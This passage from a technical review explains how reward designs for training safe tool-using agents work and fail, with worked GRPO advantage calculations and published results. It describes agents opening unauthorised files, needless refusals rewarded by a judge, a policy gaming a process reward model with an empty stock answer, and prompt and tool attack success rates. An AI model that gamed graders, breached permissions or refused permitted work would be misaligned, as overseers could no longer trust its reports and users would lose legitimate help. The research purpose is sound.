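|---|---|---|
| All four | 84.1% | 79.5% |
| Without response safety | 72.1% | Nearly unchanged |
| Without tool-use safety | 78.4% | Nearly unchanged |
| Without argument safety | 90.3% | 75.7% |
| Without helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4% |

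Loye and colleagues conclude that all four dimensions are necessary, but whether to include argument safety depends on how much one values accuracy, because removing that dimension raised the safety score by 6.2 points and lowered accuracy by 3.8. Removing response safety, the dimension that rewards refusals, caused the largest loss, so much of the improvement probably came from refusing more harmful requests. It made little difference whether the weights were fixed or set by GPT-5.1 for each task, at most 3 points of safety and 1 point of accuracy.

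Scores also depend on the quality of the checklists. When people revised GPT-5.1's checklists for 200 tasks, mostly making them stricter, the scores changed by an average of 0.11 on the scale from −1 to 1. Scores varied by about as much when GPT-5.1 wrote several checklists for the same task. The difference between GPT-5.1's checklists and the human revisions was largest on sensitive tasks, where the right behaviour is least obvious.

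Another reason for caution is one of the paper's own examples, in which a user asks a phone agent to clear out unnecessary apps. The models trained with rules, with the guard model or by imitation all delete a banking app, while the checklist-trained model asks the user which apps to remove. Loye and colleagues say that it detected the risk. But the model wrote in its reasoning that it asked because it had no way to check the apps' sizes, and it never called the search tool that would have listed them. The checklist would reward asking whatever the reason.

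### A judge that compares trajectories

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, change both the reward and the choices open to the agent. In their method, MOSAIC, the agent plans, can write a separate safety check, and then either acts or refuses. It decides at each turn whether a safety check is worthwhile. Refusing is a tool call that ends the task and states a reason, so the reward can directly encourage or discourage it.

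For each task, the policy produces four trajectories, and GPT-4o compares every pair. It reads the full record, including the reasoning and tool calls. A trajectory earns 1 for each comparison it wins, 0.5 for each tie and 0 for each loss. The full reward is

R = r_align + r_format − p_length.

- r_align is the total from the three comparisons, between 0 and 3.
- r_format is between 0 and 2 and depends only on whether the output has the right structure.
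- p_length is max(0, (L − 400)/400), where L is the number of tokens in a turn. A turn of 600 tokens costs 0.5.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that comparisons avoid the need for an absolute standard of safe behaviour, but the judge's instructions still contain part of one. They require the agent to refuse harmful tasks immediately, forbid it from refusing benign ones, and favour helping in ambiguous cases.

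Even so, the judge did not always follow them. In one training example, a user makes a harmless request for a summary of research on sound therapy. In one trajectory, the agent finds a paper in the available files and summarises it. In two others it answers from general knowledge, and in a fourth it refuses. The judge prefers the refusal to both answers from general knowledge.

| Trajectory | r_align | Advantage from r_align alone |
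|---|---|---|
| Reads the paper and summarises it | 2.5 | +1.10 |
| Refuses | 2.0 | +0.55 |
| Gives general information | 1.0 | −0.55 |
| Lists frequencies without a source | 0.5 | −1.10 |

The update therefore makes a needless refusal more likely. The judge also tends to pick whichever trajectory comes first, and did so in about 60% of comparisons in one run. The researchers randomise the order, so this bias adds noise but doesn't favour any particular trajectory on average.

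A pairwise judge can rank four unsafe trajectories and move the policy toward the least unsafe one, which a yes-or-no verdict cannot do. But r_align always averages 1.5 across the group, so a fault that all four trajectories share receives no net penalty. If the invoice agent opens the unauthorised file every time, the comparisons can train it to pay more reliably or write a better report, but not to leave the file alone. The signal also weakened during training, as ties rose from about half of all comparisons to about three quarters by step 50.

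### Gains and losses by model

Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained four open models on Agent-SafetyBench and tested them on other benchmarks. The table gives results before and after training. The harm score comes from AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks paired with similar harmless ones, and the attacks come from Agent Security Bench.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4 | Qwen3-30B |
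|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% | 98% → 98% |
| Benign tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% | 34% → 39% |
| Successful attacks through the prompt | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% | 31% → 26% |
| Successful attacks through a tool | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% | 30% → 18% |
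| Other benign tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% | 84% → 79% |

The method helped most where a model had been weakest. Qwen2.5-7B became less harmful, and Qwen3-4B completed almost twice as many benign tasks while using about a quarter as many tokens per turn. Phi-4's refusal rate on benign AgentHarm tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but it also complied with more harmful requests and became easier to attack by both routes. The judge's instruction to help in ambiguous cases may have contributed to this, since it pushes an overcautious model toward acting.

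An agent can also do less harm because it has become less useful. On PrivacyLens, which tests whether agents leak private information while using tools, leaks fell from 32% to 26% of trajectories for Qwen2.5-7B and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4. Among helpful responses, the leak rate fell from 48% to 37% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 42% to 41% for Phi-4, so Phi-4's overall drop came mostly from being less helpful.

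Some of the benefit does not require training. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the safety-check prompt and the refusal tool, with no other change. Its harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07, and its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 0% to 92%. It also began to refuse 19% of benign tasks. Designers should therefore measure the effect of the prompt and refusal tool alone before crediting the reward.

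### How much the results vary between training runs

The results for each model come from one training run, but the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with the same settings. The harm scores in these runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, all below the original 0.18, so training seems to reduce harm, though not reliably by half. Protection against attacks was less dependable. In one of the six runs, attacks through the prompt succeeded 56% of the time, slightly more than before training.

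This spread helps test two claims about why the method works. In one variant, Agarwal and colleagues removed the separate safety check but kept the refusal tool. In the other, they replaced the comparisons with a *pointwise* judge, which labels each trajectory appropriate or inappropriate on its own. They trained each variant once. The third column below estimates the range where one more run of the full method would fall 95% of the time, based on the six repeated runs and assuming results follow a bell curve.

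| Measure | Six runs of the full method | Expected range for one more run | No safety check | Pointwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.03–0.15 | 0–0.25 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 75–94% | 61–100% | 59% | 79% |
| Successful attacks through the prompt | 29–56% | 14–70% | 49% | 51% |
| Successful attacks through a tool | 25–43% | 14–52% | 24% | 44% |
| Score on benign tasks not refused | 0.56–0.62 | 0.51–0.66 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

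Agarwal and colleagues say that two of the pointwise judge's worse results, on attacks through a tool and on benign tasks, fall outside the full method's 95% confidence interval. But that interval is for the average of six runs, and a single run varies more than an average. Every pointwise result in the table falls within the range expected for one more run of the full method. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that pairwise judging works better, though the theoretical argument for it is sound.

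The evidence for the safety check is stronger. Without it, the model refused fewer harmful tasks and did worse on benign ones, by more than chance would normally explain. But the model's harm score without the check was 0.12, close to the full method's average of 0.10, so the experiment does not show that the check reduced harm.

The same caution applies to the choice of judge. Replacing GPT-4o with Kimi-K2, an open model, gave a harm score of 0.08 and a benign refusal rate of 24%, both within the range of the six runs. The 1.6-point difference between the checklist and the rules on Qwen3-14B is also smaller than most of the variation here.

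### Safety scores for individual turns

RUBAS and MOSAIC both measure more than task success, but each gives the policy only one number for the whole trajectory. Loye and colleagues call their reward dense because it draws on many criteria, but the policy receives it only once. A single reward per trajectory is less of a problem in RUBAS, where training tasks last at most four turns, than in MOSAIC, where they can last twenty.

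Checking every step can still produce only one safety label for the whole trajectory. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to operate a desktop computer and plants hazards in ordinary tasks, such as deceptive pop-ups, fake websites and stray passwords. After every action, a program checks whether the agent has triggered the hazard, because the agent could do so and then restore the screen to normal before the end. If the program detects this even once, it marks the entire trajectory unsafe.

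Kang and colleagues used these checks to prepare safe demonstrations for the model to imitate, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only task success. Reinforcement learning raised success on a benchmark of computer tasks from 49.7% to 54.2%, while the share of attacks avoided fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. The model mostly kept the safety it had learned by imitation, at least through this amount of training.

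Sha and colleagues come closer to a turn-by-turn reward, since they describe computing their rule-based reward at each step. But some of their rules span several turns, such as asking for confirmation and then obeying the answer. They also did not test the effect of reward timing.

A medical study gives limited evidence of what can go wrong without such rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents: When Dense Rewards Beat Outcome Rewards* (2026) trained a model that gathers findings before making a diagnosis. With only an outcome reward, the average value of its decisions rose from 0.251 to 0.285 over three training runs, but the value for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The test set contained only two high-risk cases, so this is only a warning sign.

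*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) offers contrary evidence from much simpler environments. Claude Sonnet repeatedly attempted three small safety puzzles and received warnings that something it had done was dangerous. Some warnings identified the step, and others covered the whole attempt. Claude ended up avoiding the danger in all three puzzles with either kind of warning, although it sometimes took longer with the vaguer ones. It needed only a round or two, which suggests that it could work out the dangerous step for itself. GRPO cannot reason about a penalty in this way, and a long office task has many more steps that could have caused the penalty.

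Designers can already produce the labels needed for turn-level safety rewards. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 9,000 steps as safe, controversial or unsafe, judging each step in light of everything that came before it. A guard model trained on part of this data caught 89% to 97% of the controversial or unsafe calls in three test sets. Qwen3Guard, which was built to moderate conversations, caught 85% in one set but under 8% in each of the other two.

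*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates labels automatically. The system writes a trajectory with one planned unsafe action, returns to the point just before it, and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safe way to carry on. It also writes a harmless task that uses the same tools, so that a guard model cannot learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous. For the invoice agent, this would produce matched examples in which it opens the unauthorised file, declines to continue, or asks a colleague.

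Such labels contain errors, and how much damage the errors do depends on how the reward uses the labels. Zheng and colleagues' guard model correctly labeled 95.7% of steps on one benchmark and 73.8% on another. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 4% of safe turns. If one flag marks a whole trajectory unsafe, about 71% of safe thirty-turn trajectories will receive the penalty. If each flag instead subtracts a small amount at that turn, the same trajectories lose credit for about one turn in twenty-five. Both groups built their guard models to check tool calls before an agent carries them out, and neither used the labels to reward the agent during training.

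## Combining task and safety rewards

Once a grader can detect breaches, each trajectory has a task score and a safety score. GRPO needs a single advantage, so the designer has to choose a rule for combining them. The choice matters most when an agent succeeds by doing harm or stays safe but fails the task.

The table applies five rules to the four trajectories from the first invoice example. A succeeds safely, B succeeds but opens the unauthorised file, C stays safe but fails, and D opens the file and fails.

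| Rule | Rewards for A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.87 | +0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| One point for the task, one for safety | 2, 1, 1, 0 | +1.22 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |
| One point for the task, but only if safe | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| One point for the task, minus 2 for a breach | 1, −1, 0, −2 | +1.16 | −0.39 | +0.39 | −1.16 |
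| One point for safety, and one for the task, but only if safe | 2, 0, 1, 0 | +1.31 | −0.78 | +0.26 | −0.78 |

Adding a point for safety breaks the tie between A and B, but B and C both get an advantage of zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages unsafe success. Subtracting a point for each breach would have the same effect, because GRPO compares trajectories only with each other.

Rewarding task completion only when the agent was safe discourages unsafe completion, but it gives an agent that stays safe and fails the task the same reward as one that causes harm. An agent that can't finish safely therefore loses no reward by causing harm. A group of trajectories with no safe success also produces no update, because they all receive the same reward even if some were safe and others were not.

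With a penalty of 2, safe failure scores higher than unsafe success. The last rule in the table ranks them the same way and also gives B and D the same score, so an agent that has already opened the file gets no extra reward for paying the invoice.

Training on an all-or-nothing reward can lower the score it is meant to raise. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path. The benchmark's overall score drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Using this score directly as the reward lowered the model's score on real scenes from 0.651 to 0.612.

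### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty makes the safe route score higher on average only if it exceeds the extra expected reward from the breach. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and the safe route succeeds 60% of the time and the unsafe route 90%. With a penalty of λ for each breach, the unsafe route averages 0.9 − λ, so the safe route is better only if λ is above 0.3. In the earlier invoice example, where the success rates were 60% with the file and 51% without it, a penalty above 0.09 would be enough. If the safe route succeeded 5% of the time and the unsafe route 95%, the penalty would have to exceed 0.9.

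A designer who doesn't know these success rates could set the penalty above 1, the full task reward. This works when the agent can tell that a step is a breach. But many plans only risk a breach, and any fixed penalty leaves some risk worth taking. With a penalty of 2, the agent gains by accepting any breach risk below 50% if doing so turns certain failure into certain success. A rule can therefore rank finished trajectories correctly and still reward the agent for risking a breach.

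Larger penalties also make grading errors more harmful. Suppose again that the grader wrongly flags 4% of safe turns, and that a trajectory loses 2 points in total if any turn is flagged. A careful thirty-turn attempt with a 60% chance of success then averages a reward of −0.81, while refusing in the first turn averages −0.08, so the agent would learn to refuse the invoice task.

### Letting training set the penalty

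The designer can set a limit on how often breaches may happen and let the training algorithm find a penalty weight that enforces it, instead of choosing the weight directly. The penalty weight is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a standard tool for optimising one quantity while limiting another. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method the most widely used way to combine reinforcement learning with constraints.

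For a limit d on the breach rate, the policy maximises

average task reward − λ · (breach rate − d),

and after each update the algorithm changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured breach rate − d)).

Here η sets how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose the limit on the breach rate is 10%, η is 0.5, and the policy takes the unsafe route in half its attempts. The multiplier rises by 0.2 per update, so after two updates it is 0.4. This is above the 0.3 at which the safe route becomes the better choice, a threshold the designer doesn't need to know. As the policy shifts to the safe route, the multiplier keeps rising until the breach rate drops below 10%, then starts to fall, by 0.03 per update when the breach rate is 4%.

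Language model developers have used this method since at least 2023. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness, each on its own set of human preferences. The algorithm then alternated between updating the policy with PPO and updating the multiplier from a moving average of recent costs. The method measured two objectives, but the reward was still sparse because both scores arrived only at the last token. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, became more helpful after this kind of training, as scored by a reward model.

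The limit applies to an average, so it can allow more breaches on some tasks than on others. Suppose a breach raises the chance of success by 0.1 on half the tasks and by 0.5 on the other half. A multiplier of 0.3 stops breaches only on the first half. To bring the overall rate down to 10%, the multiplier must rise to about 0.5, and the remaining breaches will be on the tasks where they help most. Suppliers whose invoices fall in the second group therefore get less protection. Later methods tighten the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

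### How normalisation can cancel the penalty

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the multiplier λ. Suppose all four trajectories pay the invoice, but two open the unauthorised file. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 − λ and 1 − λ. The advantages are +0.87 for the safe trajectories and −0.87 for the unsafe ones whether λ is 0.1 or 10, so raising λ does not strengthen the update.

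In a mixed group, raising the penalty does change the update, but partly by weakening the effect of the task reward. With a penalty of 10, the four original trajectories get +0.95, −0.78, +0.78 and −0.95. The gap between safe success and safe failure is 0.17, down from 0.77 with a penalty of 2. Girgis and colleagues prove that, in general, when rewards share one standard deviation, changing the weight of one also changes the influence of the others.

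To fix this, they normalise the task reward and each type of violation separately within the group, then apply the multipliers. In the driving experiment, they set a 1% limit on each of three violations: collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The table gives the benchmark's overall score on real scenes and on synthetic scenes that test whether the car can correct its course.

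| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, with the overall score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, with the best fixed weights tested | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO with multipliers, combined before normalising | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO with multipliers, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |

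Multipliers helped much more than any fixed weights the researchers tried, and separate normalisation helped further. But the trained model did not meet its limits on these tests. It stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes and 83.0% of synthetic ones, against a target of 99%. It also made less progress along the route than before. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same separate normalisation to train robots, because a fixed penalty makes the result depend heavily on a hand-picked weight.

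### How a biased grader shifts the limit

A grader can rank responses well and still misjudge how common a problem is. GRPO's comparisons within a group need only the ranking, but the multiplier depends on how the grader's average compares with the limit. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows that if the grader overstates the breach rate by b, training with a limit of d settles at a true rate of d − b. With a limit of 10% and a grader that overstates by 4 points, the true breach rate settles at 6%. If the grader overstates by more than 10 points, even a perfect policy seems to violate the limit, and the multiplier rises to its cap. If the grader understates the rate by enough, the limit never takes effect.

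Han trained a small model that reads images and text, with limits of 10% each on helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. On labelled responses to harmless requests, the grader reported a refusal rate of 18% when the true rate was 2%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm. To correct this, Han labelled a few hundred training responses and used them to convert the grader's scores into realistic rates. The base reward kept the original scores because the conversion would have given many different responses the same score.

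| Training, average of three runs | Harmful answers to 1,037 adversarial requests |
|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% |
| Limits and corrected rates, combined before normalising | 10.2% |
| Limits and uncorrected rates, normalised separately | 7.6% |
| Limits and corrected rates, normalised separately | 4.8% |

Both repairs were necessary. Correcting the rates did not help while normalisation was cancelling the multiplier. On HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in images and was not used in training, the two repairs together reduced harmful answers from 28.9% to 12.8%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0% in a test of 100. By comparison, instructing the model to decline harmful requests, without any training, reduced harmful answers to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the harmless requests.

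Han also tested whether a fixed weight could replace the multiplier. In one run, the multiplier peaked at about 2 and settled near 1.4, and 7.6% of answers were harmful. A fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1%, about as good, while a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, no better than training without a limit. With a different grader, the weight of 2 gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for a corrected limit. A fixed weight can therefore work, but the designer has to search for it again whenever the grader changes. All these tests used single answers, not agents with tools.

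### Normalising each reward first

Normalising rewards separately is useful even without a limit or multiplier. Liu and colleagues do this in GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). In their example, two trajectories each receive two rewards, and each reward is 0 or 1. If the total rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, although the better trajectory now meets both objectives instead of one. GDPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. It then rescales the advantages across the batch to keep their size stable.

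GDPO preserves more information but does not determine which objective takes priority. It gives the four invoice trajectories +1.73, 0, 0 and −1.73 before the rescaling, so B and C are still tied. It also can't always separate trajectories with equal total rewards. Liu and colleagues expect nonzero advantages when one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly.

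GDPO also gives more weight to whichever reward has the more lopsided results in a group. If four of eight trajectories succeed and one of those successes is the only trajectory to open the unauthorised file, the unsafe success gets an advantage of −1.54 before rescaling and a safe failure gets −0.58. If instead four trajectories open the file and one of them is the only success, the unsafe success gets +1.54 and a safe failure gets +0.58. An unsafe trajectory that solves a hard task can therefore get the largest advantage in its group, and hard tasks are where an agent has most reason to take unsafe shortcuts.

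Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. On tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76.3%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting. When the only change to GRPO was removing the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format.

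### When the easier reward wins

In the mathematics experiments, models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. The smallest model reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. In tests on a larger model, lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the pressure to stay under the limit.

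Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one was more effective. A short answer then earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
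| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version was more accurate than the original model, and its answers were still far shorter.

Designers should choose which reward depends on the other according to their priorities, not according to which is easier to earn. Safety is often the easier reward, since an agent can earn it in full by refusing every task. But if a designer therefore rewarded safety only when the task succeeded, the four invoice trajectories would earn 2, 1, 0 and 0, with advantages of +1.31 for A, +0.26 for B and −0.78 for both C and D. The update would reinforce unsafe success and punish safe failure. If safety comes first, the task reward should depend on safety, as in the last rule of the first table. An agent that never manages to succeed safely may then settle for refusing, so it needs some training tasks on which safe success is within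 reach.

### Keeping the more important objective in charge

Conditions of this kind discard information. If the agent earns nothing for the task after a breach, the reward no longer distinguishes an unsafe success from an unsafe failure. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, propose a softer rule called PAPO. The designer names one objective as primary and the other as auxiliary. PAPO normalises each within the group, then combines the two advantages according to whether they agree. If they have the same sign, it adds them:

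A = A_primary + α · A_auxiliary.

If they conflict, the auxiliary advantage can shrink the primary one but cannot reverse it:

A = A_primary · (1 − tanh(α · |A_auxiliary| / |A_primary|)).

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows, so the factor in brackets stays above zero. PAPO then normalises the combined advantages within the group again. With safety as the primary objective and α = 1, the four invoice trajectories get +1.22, −0.14, +0.14 and −1.22, so safe failure scores slightly higher than unsafe success.

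The rule is better at ranking safe trajectories above unsafe ones than at giving unsafe ones a negative advantage. In the group of eight where four trajectories contained a breach and one of those four was the only success, PAPO ranks the safe failures (+0.84) above the unsafe success (+0.19), whereas GDPO ranks the unsafe success higher. But the unsafe success still has a positive advantage after PAPO's final normalisation, so the update makes it somewhat more likely. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this step can change the sign of an advantage. If every trajectory in a group contains the breach, all the safety advantages are zero and the task reward alone determines the update.

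Yuan and colleagues made correctness the primary objective in most of their experiments. On six sets of mathematics problems, with short answers as the auxiliary objective, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with PAPO averaged 59.9% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for GRPO and 50.9% for GDPO. PAPO also kept more answers within the length limit than either. On a tool-use benchmark, it scored 89.9%, compared with 87.7% for GRPO, with the same number of tool calls. In one further experiment, they made safety primary and helpfulness auxiliary for two models that read images, and they report that PAPO improved safety and kept the models helpful.

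### A veto for serious violations

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, don't let safety trade against performance at all. They train an agent to talk with people who have dementia, using a simulated patient. A judge gives each finished conversation three scores for the quality of care, and changes in the patient's distress and resistance supply a reward for every turn. Their method, T²-GRPO, ranks the trajectories on each measure and adds the ranks to get a performance advantage. Another judge checks for serious violations, such as approving something dangerous. The final advantage is

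A = the performance advantage, if there was no violation; −λ, if there was.

If performance is just success at the invoice task and λ is 1, trajectory A gets an advantage of +0.67, C gets −0.67 for failing safely, and the harmful trajectories B and D both get −1. The veto still discourages a breach when every trajectory in a group commits the same one, because each gets −λ. Under GRPO, a penalty they all share cancels out, so only differences in task success affect the update.

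Song and colleagues state that every violating trajectory ranks below every safe one. This is guaranteed only if λ is larger than 5, because their performance advantage is a sum of five ranks between −1 and 1 and can be as low as −5. The veto also has a credit assignment problem, because it penalises every turn of a violating conversation, including the considerate ones.

The table compares versions of the method on 200 new scenarios.

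| Version | Quality of care (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Ranks and turn rewards, without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto accounts for nearly all the improvement in safety but slightly lowers quality when used alone. The turn rewards and the ranking account for the improvement in quality. With 200 scenarios, the difference between 2.8% and 2.1% is too small to support a firm conclusion. Even with the veto, about one conversation in fifty contained a violation, so training this way makes serious harm rarer but does not rule it out.

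### Mixing policies instead of rewards

All these rules set the balance between task and safety during training. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a method that sets the balance when the model is in use. PRISM trains a separate policy for each reward, plus one negative policy that learns to fail on any of them. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects which one the network uses. For each token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the positive policies' scores for every possible next token and subtracts a small multiple of the negative policy's scores. An operator can change the weights without retraining.

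Suppose the invoice agent must choose between opening the file and asking a colleague. The task policy gives opening the file a probability of 90%, and the safety policy gives it 1%. If we leave out the negative policy, equal weights produce a combined probability of about 23%, and a safety weight of 0.8 lowers it to about 4%. The weights make the breach less likely but don't forbid it, and an operator in a hurry could reduce the safety weight.

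On three sets of prompts that test helpfulness and safety, PRISM scored highest on both measures. On one set, helpfulness was 3.17 and harmlessness 3.65, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for GRPO with summed rewards. On the set most focused on safety, harmlessness was 6.36 compared with 6.34, which is no real difference. On tool calling, PRISM reached 53.5% overall accuracy, compared with 52.1% for GDPO. Changing the weights shifted the model's behaviour as intended, but Liang and colleagues showed this for correctness, format and length, not for safety. Computation also grows with the number of policies, because the network runs once per policy at every token.

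### Giving safety its own training tasks

A designer can also leave the task reward alone and add separate training tasks that reward good conduct. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tested this by generating realistic conversations in which honesty, openness to correction, caution about risk and similar traits are hard to maintain. In one, a manager has 50 minutes before an important visit and wants new firmware sent to 620 warehouse robots, most of them in the middle of a job, to make their lights brighter. Each conversation has its own checklist, which in this case rewards trying the change on a few robots at their chargers, with a way to undo it.

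Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of compute. They report that the trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other safety and benefit tests and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Its scores were statistically significantly higher on 30 tests and lower on 3. The model deceived less when using tools, although the added conversations did not train tool use directly.

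In another run, the added conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking and deception. This is good evidence that conduct learned in one area can spread to others. The run does not show how much of the benefit came from the traits themselves, because the comparison model was trained on standard data in place of the added conversations, not on similar conversations with ordinary checklists.

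The trait-trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, and later training on harmful medical advice damaged it less. The medical-advice comparison is weaker because the other model had undergone no reinforcement learning.

With this approach, nobody has to list every possible breach by the invoice agent. But the other 95% of the training would still reward opening the file whenever that helps with the payment, and the trait tasks would have to outweigh that pressure. Designers can use trait tasks with any rule for combining rewards, though Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test this.

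### Which rule to use

How to combine task and safety rewards depends on whether the designer would accept some harm in exchange for more task success, and on whether a limit on harm applies to the whole workload or to every trajectory.

| What the designer wants | Suitable rule | Example for the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tradeable preference | A weighted sum of separately normalised rewards, or policy mixing if the balance has to change after training | Asking colleagues fewer questions, at some cost in accuracy | The easier reward can dominate whatever the weights |
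| A hard limit on a rate | A Lagrange multiplier, with separate normalisation and a grader whose rates are accurate | Asking for needless confirmation on at most 5% of invoices | The limit covers only the average, and training may end before the policy meets it |
| A hard limit on every trajectory | Permissions that block the action, or a veto where blocking is impossible | Never opening the unauthorised file | A veto makes violations rarer but does not prevent them |
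| A strict priority | A point for safety and a task reward that depends on it, or PAPO with safety as the primary objective | Preferring a late payment to a breach of privacy | The agent may still take risks, because the rule ranks only finished trajectories |

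## Checking whether the new reward is being gamed

Each reward a designer adds brings another grader that the policy can exploit. Suppose each grader has a 10% chance of containing a gap that training will find. With four independent graders, the chance of at least one such gap is 34%. If the training system adds the rewards together, the policy can raise the total by exploiting a single gap.

An accurate grader can still be gamed. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that developers usually test process reward models on how well they locate errors or rank correct solutions above wrong ones. Neither test shows how the grader behaves when a policy is optimising its score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

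Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, show how wide the gap can become. They used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on AIME problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward.

| Process reward model | Its score during training | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Never above about 4% |
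| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

In the Qwen run, the policy ended up answering every problem with the same stock sentence, a promise to solve it step by step. The grader gave this full marks because the sentence contained no error. A policy this small rarely solves AIME problems, so accuracy may have had little room to rise, but giving full marks to an empty answer is still a fault in the grader.

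Five checks can reveal this kind of gaming before anyone relies on the agent.

### Separate curves and an outside grader

The designer should start by plotting the average of each reward separately, because the total can hide a problem. The table gives invented figures for an invoice agent with three rewards. The last row comes from a log of file permissions, which is not used to calculate the reward.

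| Measure | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment test | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Safety judge | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Judge of the agent's written report | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Total reward | 1.60 | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Trajectories with a breach, from the log | 30% | 18% | 28% |

The total reward rises throughout training, but the payment test score peaks halfway. The report judge's score climbs to its maximum while task success stalls or falls, which is a warning sign of gaming. It isn't proof, because an easy reward can dominate training without any gaming. The designer should plot raw scores, because GRPO's advantages and a pairwise judge's scores each have a fixed average within a group, even when the model improves.

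Next, the designer should score a random sample of trajectories from each checkpoint with a grader that training did not use. The grader could be a permission log, a hidden test suite, a person, or a judge built on a different model. It is a bad result if the training score rises while the outside score stays flat or gets worse. In the table, the safety judge's scores are best at the end, although breaches have become more common since the middle of training. With 200 trajectories per checkpoint, a rise from 18% to 28% would probably not be due to chance.

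The outside grader stays useful only if the designer keeps its scores out of training and tuning. Repeatedly choosing checkpoints or reward weights by those scores would start to select for whatever the grader overrates.

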